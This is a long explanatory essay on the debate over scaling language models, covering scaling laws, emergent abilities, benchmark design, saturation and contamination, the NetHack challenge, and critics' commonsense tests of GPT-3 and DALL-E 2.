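The pseudonymous essayist Gwern drew the boldest conclusion in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. According to what he calls the strong scaling hypothesis, researchers who have an architecture that scales can simply train larger networks on more varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data. He notes that human brains look much like scaled-up primate brains.

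To argue that predicting text should lead to intelligence, he describes what a model learns during training. First it learns that "e" is more common than "z", which lowers its error from 8 bits per character to about 5. (A bit is another unit of loss, about 0.69 of the unit used above.) Then it learns words, then which words go together, then grammar. Each stage lowers the error by less than the one before. Readers notice the wrong pronoun in "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things", but always getting such pronouns right, rather than guessing, lowers a model's error by less than 0.02 bits per character.

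By Gwern's figures, people predict text at about 0.7 bits per character, and models were more than 0.4 bits behind. He thought that gap contained everything the models still got wrong, such as whether ice cream melts in a freezer or whether a character who died ten sentences ago can speak. If he was right, a small fall in loss late in training may matter more than a large one early on, and a 16% improvement could matter a great deal.

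The argument had long felt to Gwern like a magic trick, because it shows that a perfect predictor would have to be intelligent but not that any feasible amount of text and computation would produce one. GPT-3 persuaded him, though he still had no idea which abilities would appear at which loss, and knew of nobody who did. Two years later he wrote that scaling was continuing and "the curves have not bent".

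### What sceptics doubted

Marcus objected in his Nautilus essay that the curves measured word prediction rather than comprehension, and that a law about one could not be used to forecast the other. Kaplan and colleagues had partly conceded this, writing that researchers still had to find out whether lower loss meant better performance on tasks people care about.

Marcus also pointed out that scaling laws, like Moore's law about computer chips, are observations and might stop holding. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly treats such a law as a local fit rather than a universal theorem. Kaplan and colleagues had already shown that their own law must fail, because their formulas for computation and for data contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten.

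Others, including Neil Thompson and colleagues in 2021, objected to the amount of computation that scaling requires. In Kaplan's measurements, when a developer spends computation in the best way, the loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.050. Halving the loss therefore takes $2^{1/0.050} = 2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much computation.

A sceptic could also accept the curves and expect little from them. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* predicted that people would make wonderful things with larger models, but that the models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't. It expected them to produce text that sounded more like abstract reasoning, and expected this to lead to little. This is a better sceptical position than predicting that the curves would bend, because anyone could later check its claim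 about the models' abilities.

### What the larger models did better

DeepMind had the best evidence, because it had trained smaller versions of Gopher on the same text. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) compares Gopher with the best of the versions that had up to 7.1 billion parameters, on 152 tasks. Gopher's result was more than 25% better on 79 of them, better by a smaller margin on 57, and no better on 16. (These are relative gains, so going from 40% to 50% correct counts as 25%.)

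The gains were large where knowledge helps, as in medicine and the humanities. On a high-school reading test, accuracy rose from 31% to 72%. The gains were small in mathematics, logic and common sense, and Gopher did worse than a smaller model on high-school mathematics. In fact-checking, larger models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but not at telling false claims from those they had no evidence about. The DeepMind team thought scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning.

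A shortage of training text does not seem to explain Gopher's weakness in mathematics. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text and still scored 32% on high-school mathematics, where guessing gets 25%. In college mathematics it scored 32%, down from Gopher's 37%. In March 2022 a sceptic had good grounds for saying that these models could not do mathematics.

In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) at Google trained chatbots with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters and paid people to rate their replies. Larger models gave more sensible, specific and interesting replies, but safety and groundedness (the share of factual claims that authoritative sources support) improved much less with size. Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) improved both, as did letting the model consult a search system and a calculator.

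Marcus summarised this as showing that bigger models become more fluent but no more trustworthy, which is slightly too strong, since Thoppilan and colleagues found some improvement from size on every measure. He also said scaling had begun to falter on truthfulness, but Gopher was the first model to do clearly better than chance on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions, and Chinchilla raised the score from 29.5% to 43.6% with no examples in the prompt. He was right that toxicity did not improve. There was little reason to expect it to, because a model that gets better at predicting internet text also gets better at predicting the toxic text in it.

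The widest survey was BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by researchers from many institutions. According to Marcus, its 442 authors found that larger models did better on many tasks but not on others, and concluded that progress would require "new approaches, rather than scale alone". Marcus said the "wall" in his title was the tasks on which performance did not improve.

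### Sudden jumps, and whether they were real

If scores stay flat as models grow, the method may never work, or the models may still be too small. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which the models had been too small. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a set of arithmetic problems, including three-digit addition, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply.

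A telling example is Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design was the problem and suggested building a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that change, so more scale overcame a limit that experts had plausibly attributed to design.

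In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their objection, a smooth improvement can look sudden if the test gives no credit for a partly right answer. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability $p^5$:

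| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

The left column rises steadily. Someone who plotted only the right column would see a model that could not add and then suddenly could.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated some of this when they found that, on six BIG-bench tasks, the loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they also saw jumps on multiple-choice tests, where an answer can't be partly right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed this up by measuring the probability that models gave to the correct choice, which can rise smoothly. That probability stayed flat until the loss on ordinary text fell below a threshold, and then rose. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that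 a measure also has to mean something for the task, since a user who wants a correct sum doesn't benefit from four right digits out of five.

Schaeffer and colleagues were probably right about arithmetic, but their argument doesn't cover every case. Under either explanation of the jumps, though, a score near zero was weak evidence in the 2022 dispute that models would continue to lack an ability.

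### Where the gains after 2022 came from

Models did become able to do mathematics and much else, but raw size accounts for surprisingly little of this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Such a card does not have enough memory for a network of GPT-3's size, so networks smaller than GPT-3 were doing things that no system could do in 2022. Size may still have helped indirectly, since developers often train small models on the output of large ones.

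Part of the improvement came from training on more and better text, as the Chinchilla results had suggested. Hoffmann and colleagues expected larger datasets to help only if the data was of high quality, and the Gopher team had already found that filtering out repetitive and low-quality pages improved its models.

Another part came from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets the model to write out its intermediate steps before the answer. Suppose someone buys seven boxes of twelve pens, gives away fifteen pens, and wants to know how many are left. A model that must answer at once has to do the whole calculation in one pass through its layers. Wei and colleagues suggest that a task with many sequential steps may need at least a comparable number of layers. If the model first writes "7 × 12 = 84", it can use that result and only has to subtract 15. Writing the extra tokens also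 gives it more computation for the problem.

In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting worked only for large models. Wei and colleagues report that it began to help at around 100 billion parameters. Anyone who experimented only on small networks would therefore not have seen the benefit of one of the most important "new approaches".

Developers turned the trick into a training method for reasoning models. They have a model attempt many problems whose answers a program can check, then use reinforcement learning to make the chains of steps that led to right answers more likely. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such models as combining reinforcement learning with search when they answer. The Codex results were an early sign of what this could achieve, since that model could usually find a correct program in 100 tries but often could not identify which one was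 correct.

The best measurement of the effect of reasoning training comes from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, while models without this training have improved by 6 points a year. This suggests that reasoning methods more than doubled the pace of improvement. But laboratories also moved effort and money to reasoning models, so the others may have improved slowly partly because they received fewer resources.

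The effect of spending is hard to separate from the effect of new methods. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though some of that pays for serving customers rather than training. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls computation, for both training and answering, the key to progress, with algorithms and data as other crucial factors. This seems right but incomplete, because reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning are themselves ways of using computation, and someone had to discover them before spending on them could improve models.

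### Costs that rise and fall

The price of any given level of performance has fallen sharply as methods have changed, whereas the sceptics' argument about cost assumed that the method would stay the same. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. It fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate that this is six times faster than the fall in the price of computation, so cheaper chips can explain only a small part of it.

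Their leading example is a much steeper fall in price than the trend. At the end of January 2025, OpenAI released a reasoning model that could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, calculates that this is a roughly 725-fold fall, whereas the trend of 13-fold a year would give about 47-fold over 18 months. Rates also differ greatly between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which Thompson co-wrote, cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

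The same paper found that the price of running the best models was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This price rises even as the previous year's level of performance gets cheaper, because developers keep spending the savings on harder problems. The sceptics were right that frontier models would be very costly, but they underestimated how soon that level of performance would become available to everyone else.

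### "Hitting a wall" and "scale is enough"

Progress did not stall, so the claim that it was "hitting a wall" was wrong if it meant that a stall was near. Frontier models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to stay hard, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Gopher and Chinchilla were barely better than guessing at mathematics, but it later became one of the strongest subjects for models. The prediction that better abstract reasoning would achieve little was also wrong.

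Marcus's narrower claim, that some abilities were not improving with size and that the field would need new approaches, held up much better. Developers got past the wall he described with step-by-step reasoning, reinforcement learning and outside tools. The Word in Context result suggests that a bigger GPT-3 might still have gained these abilities. But the laboratories chose other methods, even though scaling alone was the simplest route and they had every incentive to take it.

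The claim that scale is enough has held up worst in the form that sceptics usually attacked, a bigger GPT-3 with nothing added. In 2020 Gwern described a broader version, in which a model 100 times larger, trained on video as well as text, would be the core of a system that plans and learns by reinforcement. The field has recognisably moved in that direction, and most of the progress came from general learning methods supplied with ever more computation. His version has held up well so far, though it has not yet produced the AGI he was arguing for.

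Marcus's objection that scaling curves measure the wrong thing still applies to newer measures. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff's work. None of them, including the two ranked highest on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

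## Benchmark scores and what they measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In 2021 and 2022, proponents pointed to language models' rapid improvement on SuperGLUE and MMLU. A third benchmark, MATH, at first supported the sceptics' case, because models could solve very few of its problems. Sceptics also doubted that a high score on any benchmark meant what people took it to mean.

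### Three tests and their human baselines

*SuperGLUE* is a set of eight language tasks that most college-educated English speakers can do (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). In one item, the test-taker chooses whether "My body cast a shadow over the grass" was caused by the sun rising or the grass being cut. The researchers created the test because machines had passed the human score on its predecessor, GLUE, in little more than a year. Their best system scored 71.5, compared with 89.8 for people, and they expected the gap to be hard to close. In January 2021, about 20 months later, Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had passed the human score.

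*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a harder benchmark of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. In one question, 4 daps equal 7 yaps, 5 yaps equal 3 baps, and the model must convert 42 baps into daps. (42 baps equal 70 yaps, which equal 40 daps.) GPT-3 got this question right but averaged only 43.9% on the benchmark, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its scores ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. It could list the order of operations in arithmetic but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

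Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, averaged 34.5% on MMLU, so GPT-3 already scored higher than the ordinary person. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%. They used the 95th-percentile score on the real exam where they knew it and an educated guess otherwise.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. In one, the solver must work out how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. (The answer is seven: one yellow pair and six mixed pairs.) The problems are not multiple-choice, so guessing hardly helps. The models tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Six university students each had an hour to solve 20 of the problems by hand. One who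 disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

The table includes a 2022 result from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical text.

| Test | Early score | Later score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 71.5 (2019) | above 89.8 (DeBERTa, January 2021) | 89.8 |
| MMLU | 43.9% (GPT-3, 2020) | 67.6% (Chinchilla, March 2022) | 34.5% (crowdworkers), 89.8% (experts, estimated) |
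| MATH | 6.9% (2021) | 50.3% (Minerva, June 2022) | 40% to 90% (six students) |

The two figures of 89.8 are a coincidence.

### What a "superhuman" score meant

Microsoft called DeBERTa's result "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, cite this claim as an example of how the field misused its tests. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

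They argue that no finite set of tasks can represent "language understanding" or "visual understanding", and that the test makers had not chosen their tasks systematically. Wang and colleagues had asked other researchers for proposals, received about 30, and dropped many because of licensing problems, awkward formats or tasks that machines already did well. The resulting benchmark covers only English. ImageNet's creators had described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects, but 45% of the pictures in its 2011 version came from the United States and about 1% from China.

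This is a convincing reply to Microsoft. But Raji and colleagues also conclude that benchmarks offer no meaningful measure of general capability, and the museum analogy doesn't support that conclusion. A haphazard sample of tasks can still be informative if systems that do well on it also do well on other tasks, which has to be measured.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, wanted to repair benchmarks rather than demote them. Bowman had helped to build SuperGLUE, and he and Dahl now judged all eight of its tasks to be effectively saturated, meaning that scores were so close to the maximum that the test could no longer register improvement. They set four conditions for a good benchmark:

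- a system should be able to score well only by having the skill in question;
- the answer key should be right and unambiguous;
- the test should be large enough, or hard enough, to detect real differences between systems;
- it should not reward systems for harmful social biases.

The condition about the answer key explains how a machine can get a "superhuman" score without superhuman understanding. Bowman and Dahl give the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but some pedants and regulators have said yes. A person taking the test gives their own opinion, while a model trained on thousands of labelled examples can learn which answer the annotators usually give, and so outscore each of them. In one study Bowman and Dahl cite, a fifth of the examples across several such datasets were significantly ambiguous.

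SuperGLUE also had a problem with size. Its pronoun task has only 146 test questions. If a system's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ questions, the typical error from luck alone is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{146}} \approx 0.025$$

for a system that is right 90% of the time. A lead of two or three points on that task could easily be chance. The problem gets worse as systems improve. According to Bowman and Dahl, detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many questions as detecting one from 80% to 81%.

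Both criticisms apply less to MMLU. It has over 14,000 test questions, so the error from chance is below half a point, and GPT-3's prompt included at most five solved examples per subject, too few for it to learn the annotators' habits. By 2021, the proponents had a fairly good argument in rising MMLU scores and a poor one in "human-level" SuperGLUE results.

### Leaked questions

A model that was trained on a test question may reproduce the answer instead of working it out, a problem researchers call contamination. Wang and colleagues kept SuperGLUE's test answers private and limited each user to six submissions a month. MMLU and MATH had less protection. Students had gathered the MMLU questions from free online sources, and many of the MATH problems are on a public website. Developers train language models on internet text, which may include these questions.

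Brown and colleagues tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Instead, they rescored GPT-3 on only the questions that shared no long run of words with the training text. Most scores barely changed. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, they flagged 29% of the questions, and removing them lowered the score by three points. Contamination was therefore far too small to explain what GPT-3 could do. However, the check could find only near-verbatim copies, so it would have missed paraphrased questions.

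### NetHack, where memorised answers don't help

The dungeon game NetHack is less prone to this problem because it creates new maps for every game. To win, a player must descend through about 50 levels, fetch an amulet and bring it back up, and a single mistake can end the game.

*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest that Marcus cited as evidence against deep learning. It drew 483 entrants, and each finalist's program played 4,096 games with different characters. Programs made of hand-written rules took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of about 5,300, nearly three times that of the best neural entry.

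That entry, RAPH, was itself a hybrid. A neural network chose its moves in fights, and hand-written rules did everything else. The result therefore supported Marcus's low opinion of deep learning for this kind of task, but not his preference for hybrids.

AutoAscend's programmers could write what they knew about the game directly into it. For example, it eats fresh, safe corpses until it is full, and if there are none, it eats its rations when hungry. It prays when it is fainting, unless it has prayed in the last 500 turns. A network that learns by reward has to discover such rules from a score that may not reflect their benefit until thousands of moves later.

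No entry came close to winning, and 5,300 is only just above a beginner's score. The score was also a poor guide to progress. ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* points out that monsters keep appearing on every level, so a program can keep collecting points near the entrance. A program that maximised its score perfectly would never finish the game. Hambro and colleagues saw entries that deliberately stayed on the upper levels, which probably helps explain why so many starved.

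Learned players caught up slowly at first. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023), Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus trained networks to imitate AutoAscend. Their best network more than doubled the median score of earlier neural players trained on recorded games, but they found that scaling alone would not be enough to match the best rule-based programs.

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models, of which GPT-5 was the strongest. The models averaged 0.7% on a scale of progress derived from human games when they chose one basic command at a time, and 2.0% when they could instead call on 78 hand-written routines, such as "explore". GPT-5 reached the fourth level in 3% of its games with basic commands and in 84% with the routines.

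On 21 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra won a game of NetHack. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, believes that this was the first recorded win by a language model. Astra won on its third attempt, using software it had written to play the game, including helper routines for the tedious parts. It could consult the game's source code, and it played a Valkyrie, one of the easier characters. Three attempts are too few to estimate reliably how often it would win, and the conditions were easier than in the 2021 contest. Still, the best program in that contest came nowhere near winning, even when it played a Valkyrie.

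Models can now also write whole rule-based players like AutoAscend, which people wrote by hand. *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) gave coding agents an empty file and access to an unpublished dungeon game, so no training data could have contained it. The finished programs played without help from a model. Astra's programs cleared 470 of 480 games on dungeons it had not seen. Being able to experiment mattered a great deal, since no model averaged more than 27% when it had to write its program in one go. This is much better evidence of ability than a score on old exam questions, although the game is simpler than NetHack.

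### When researchers share no test

Having no common test is the opposite problem to trusting one test too much. Pruning means removing parameters from a neural network so that it is smaller and takes less computation to run. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 81 pruning papers to find out which method was best.

They could not find out. The papers used 195 different combinations of dataset and network, and the most common one appeared in only 22 papers. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no other, and another quarter with just one. Dozens of methods had never been compared with another method in anyone else's paper. The papers also measured size, speed and accuracy in different ways, and most did not say how much their results varied by chance.

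Blalock and colleagues found that simple pruning methods shrink networks a lot with little or no loss of accuracy, but they could not establish whether newer methods beat older ones. JPT's *Eye-Catching Advances in Some AI Fields Are Not Real* lists similar problems in other areas of AI. For example, when researchers reproduced seven neural recommendation systems, of the kind that streaming services use, six failed to beat properly tuned versions of much simpler, older methods.

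This is good evidence that many individual papers oversold their methods. It has less bearing on GPT-3 or Chinchilla, whose developers ran them on the same tests as earlier models and found large gains.

### How benchmarks made the field faster and narrower

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that benchmarks helped deep learning take over AI. Their history draws on interviews, archives and computational analysis. Until the late 1980s, they write, AI researchers set their own agenda and judged one another's work by peer review and theoretical argument. The field split into rival camps, and the second AI winter followed. The US government then began to demand measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest.

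As Raji and colleagues describe it, all competitors got the same training examples, and a referee scored their programs. Researchers who had seen new results twice a year could now test an idea every hour. Newcomers could contribute without first deciding what intelligence is.

Koch and Peterson think that much of AI's later success came from this change, but that it also narrowed the field. The tests scored systems on how accurately they predicted, not on whether they were explainable, theoretically interesting or cheap to run. Deep learning gained the most from larger datasets and faster computers, so it won the contests, and other lines of research shrank. They call the result a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which can be very productive but reduces diversity.

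The claim about speed is easier to accept than the claim about narrowing. Researchers might have converged on deep learning under any system of evaluation because it worked better. The NetHack contest was a benchmark too, and hand-written rules won it. But an approach that needs ten years to mature will keep losing contests until then, as neural networks did for a long time. If Koch and Peterson are right, the alternatives that Marcus favoured have performed poorly partly because researchers neglected them. That would make their poor results weaker evidence against them, but it would not diminish what deep learning achieved.

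### Saturated tests and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Models saturated MMLU and MATH, as they had SuperGLUE. OpenAI reported 86.4% on MMLU for GPT-4 in March 2023. In September 2024, it reported that its reasoning model o1 scored 92.3% on MMLU, above the estimate for experts, and about 95% on a sample of MATH problems. Saturation took four years from release for MMLU and three and a half for MATH, longer than for SuperGLUE.

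In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated from their results on MATH that a model would need about $10^{35}$ parameters to score 40%, and concluded that the field would need new algorithms. Minerva passed 40% the next year with 540 billion parameters ($5.4 \times 10^{11}$). It had extra mathematical training, wrote out its steps, and took the most common answer from many attempts. The conclusion was therefore right, but the new methods came much sooner than a reader of the paper would have guessed.

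A saturated test can't show whether models are still improving, and a new, harder one can't be compared directly with the old. Epoch AI gets round this with its Capabilities Index, which puts models and benchmarks on one scale. It gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$, and chooses the numbers that best fit all the known scores by the formula

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

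where $a_b$ sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50%. If $a_b = 1$, one more unit of capability lifts a score from 50% to 73% in the middle of the range, but only from 95% to 98% near the top and from 2% to 5% near the bottom. Steady progress therefore looks like stagnation on a test that is far too easy or far too hard. This may be one reason why MATH looked so remote in 2021, when every model scored below 7%.

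The index can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, even if they share no useful test, because the sets of tests run on different models overlap. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, set by GPT-6 Astra. That is about four months' progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

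A higher score on one test shows that a model has become better at that kind of question, provided it had not seen the questions before. A higher index score shows broader improvement, because a single number can summarise many tests only if scores on them tend to rise together. This partly answers Raji and colleagues, who doubted that such tests could measure anything general. But the index covers only work that somebody has turned into a test, and its units are arbitrary, so a score of 174 does not measure how close a model is to AGI.

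A score also can't show whether a model is good enough for a particular use. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed in 2012 that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but that judging whether a mushroom is safe to eat might require 99% or more.

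## Tests designed to expose failure

A benchmark score doesn't measure how a system will behave on inputs outside the test, so some sceptics wrote questions they expected the systems to get wrong. Proponents reran many of the questions on newer models, and in June 2022 the two sides argued about how to interpret the results.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

Work on image recognition had already produced two explanations of why a network can do well on tests and then fail in use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. One of its examples is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by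 a metal token visible in the picture. Pneumonia rates differ between hospitals, so identifying the hospital was enough for a reasonably good guess.

An ordinary test cannot detect this, because researchers usually make the test set by putting aside a random part of their data, and the tokens are in that part too. More data may not help either. Most cows stand on grass, so a network that identifies cows by the grass will do well on a million more photographs but fail when shown a cow on a beach.

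In the second explanation, the data do not determine which rule the network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on ordinary test data. An invented example shows how this can happen. A tiny network computes

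$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

where $x_1$ is 1 if the lung looks cloudy and $x_2$ is 1 if the scan shows a token. Suppose that in the training data every pneumonia patient has both and nobody else has either. The network is then perfect whenever $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. Since $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, gradient descent changes both parameters by the same amount at every step, and the difference between them stays at its random starting value. A network that starts at 0.5 and 0.1 ends at 0.7 and 0.3. One that starts at 0.1 and 0.5 ends at 0.3 and 0.7. Both score 100% on similar scans. But given a cloudy lung with no token, the first outputs 0.7 and the second 0.3, so if anything above 0.5 counts as pneumonia, the second misses the disease.

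D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in full-sized systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records. They trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random starting values. The networks scored about the same on ordinary tests but scored differently on stress tests, which probe for a particular weakness.

This finding supports both sides of the dispute. A developer who looks only at the ordinary score can't tell a brittle network from one that follows a sound rule. But if one of several equally accurate networks does follow a sound rule, the brittleness of the others doesn't show that deep learning can't produce one.

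### GPT-3 and the grape juice

GPT-3 had no single task, so its critics had to look for weak spots by hand. OpenAI had given the media wide access to the model but put off repeated requests from Marcus and Davis for research access. Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had access, ran their prompts in August 2020. Marcus and Davis presented the results in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review.

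Each prompt began a short story for GPT-3 to finish. In the best-known one, you pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks okay, and you have a bad cold and can't smell anything. You are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." At the same setting, when the person in the story had added bleach, GPT-3's continuation had them go to the hospital rather than die.

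The article sorted the errors into six kinds:

| Kind of error | Situation in the prompt | GPT-3's continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Grape juice in cranberry juice | The drinker dies |
| Physical | A table is wider than the doorway | Cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half |
| Social | A lawyer's suit is stained, but a stylish bathing suit is clean | The lawyer wears the bathing suit to court |
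| Tracking objects | Clothes are at the dry cleaner's; where are they? | "I have a lot of clothes." |
| Psychological | Penny tells Janet not to buy Jack a top, because he has one | Janet says she will get him a top |
| Non sequitur | Someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette | A man founds the Cremation Association of North America |

All six examples were failures, but the full record is more mixed. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists 157 tests of about 80 prompts, most of them run at two settings. Marcus and Davis judged 71 of the continuations reasonable, 70 clearly wrong and 16 flawed. They rightly called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be hard and had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped any prompt that the game answered sensibly and kept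 no record of how many they dropped.

GPT-3 could also answer the grape juice question correctly. When the prompt explained that some mixtures were dangerous and others fine, and offered a choice of two answers, it picked "This is a safe mixture". Marcus and Davis reported this themselves, and objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will produce the right answer. Their objection is a very good reason not to rely on GPT-3 for advice about mixing drinks, but it is weaker support for their further claim that GPT-3 learned correlations between words "and nothing more". The original prompt reads like the opening of a murder mystery, so a death is a plausible continuation for a program that predicts text.

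Other people had the same experience with wording. A user of the forum LessWrong gave GPT-3 questions that GPT-2 had failed, framed as a conversation with Stephen Hawking, who was to answer correctly even when the questions were silly. In *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, the user reports that GPT-3 handled all of them well. Asked how many cookies are on two plates with one cookie each, "Hawking" replied, "Two, of course."

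### One good picture in ten

Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) used Aaronson's access to DALL-E 2 to test the system in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*. They wrote 14 captions, all much harder than the ones in circulation, and had the system make ten pictures for each. Five captions produced at least one completely correct picture, but none produced ten.

They found the visual quality "stunning". Asked for a man standing in the shadow of a maple tree on a January afternoon in New England, DALL-E 2 correctly drew the tree without leaves, which they had expected to be difficult, but none of the ten pictures put the man in the tree's shadow. The system generally included the two or three objects a caption mentioned but was bad at depicting the relations between them. For "An old man is talking to his parents", no picture showed an old man with two even older people. Half of the oil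 paintings of a couple caught in a downpour with "no umbrellas" included an umbrella.

As with Codex, whether this counts as success depends on the use. An illustrator needs only one good picture out of ten, but a safety-critical system must meet a much higher standard, as Marcus and colleagues say. Fourteen deliberately hard captions are too few to give a useful success rate, but they did show a consistent difficulty with relations, which OpenAI's paper had also reported.

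### Questions with no answer

Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender asked GPT-3 questions that made no sense. *The Economist* published the results in June 2022 in Hofstadter's essay *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. GPT-3 answered that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and it gave October 2016 as the date when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He concluded that there were no concepts behind its fluent prose.

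A quick reply on LessWrong, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, used a prompt that told GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" whenever a question was nonsense, and it began to do so. The computational neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski made the same point in slides published by the National Academies, where GPT-3 answered "Nonsense" to Hofstadter's question about the bridge when the prompt allowed that answer.

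So GPT-3 had some information that separated sense from nonsense, and Hofstadter's way of asking had not brought it out. But how much information? One commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that the warning makes the task far easier. Suppose that, before reading a question, you think the chance that it is nonsense is 1 in 10,000 if nobody has warned you and 1 in 3 if somebody has. To become 80% sure, you need evidence that is more likely to come from a nonsense question than from a sensible one by a factor of

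$$\frac{0.8/0.2}{(1/3)/(2/3)} = 8 \ \text{ with the warning,} \qquad \frac{0.8/0.2}{0.0001/0.9999} \approx 40{,}000 \ \text{ without it.}$$

Crude cues, such as how rarely "transported" and "Egypt" occur together in this way, might account for a factor of 8, but a factor of 40,000 probably requires some grasp of what bridges and countries are.

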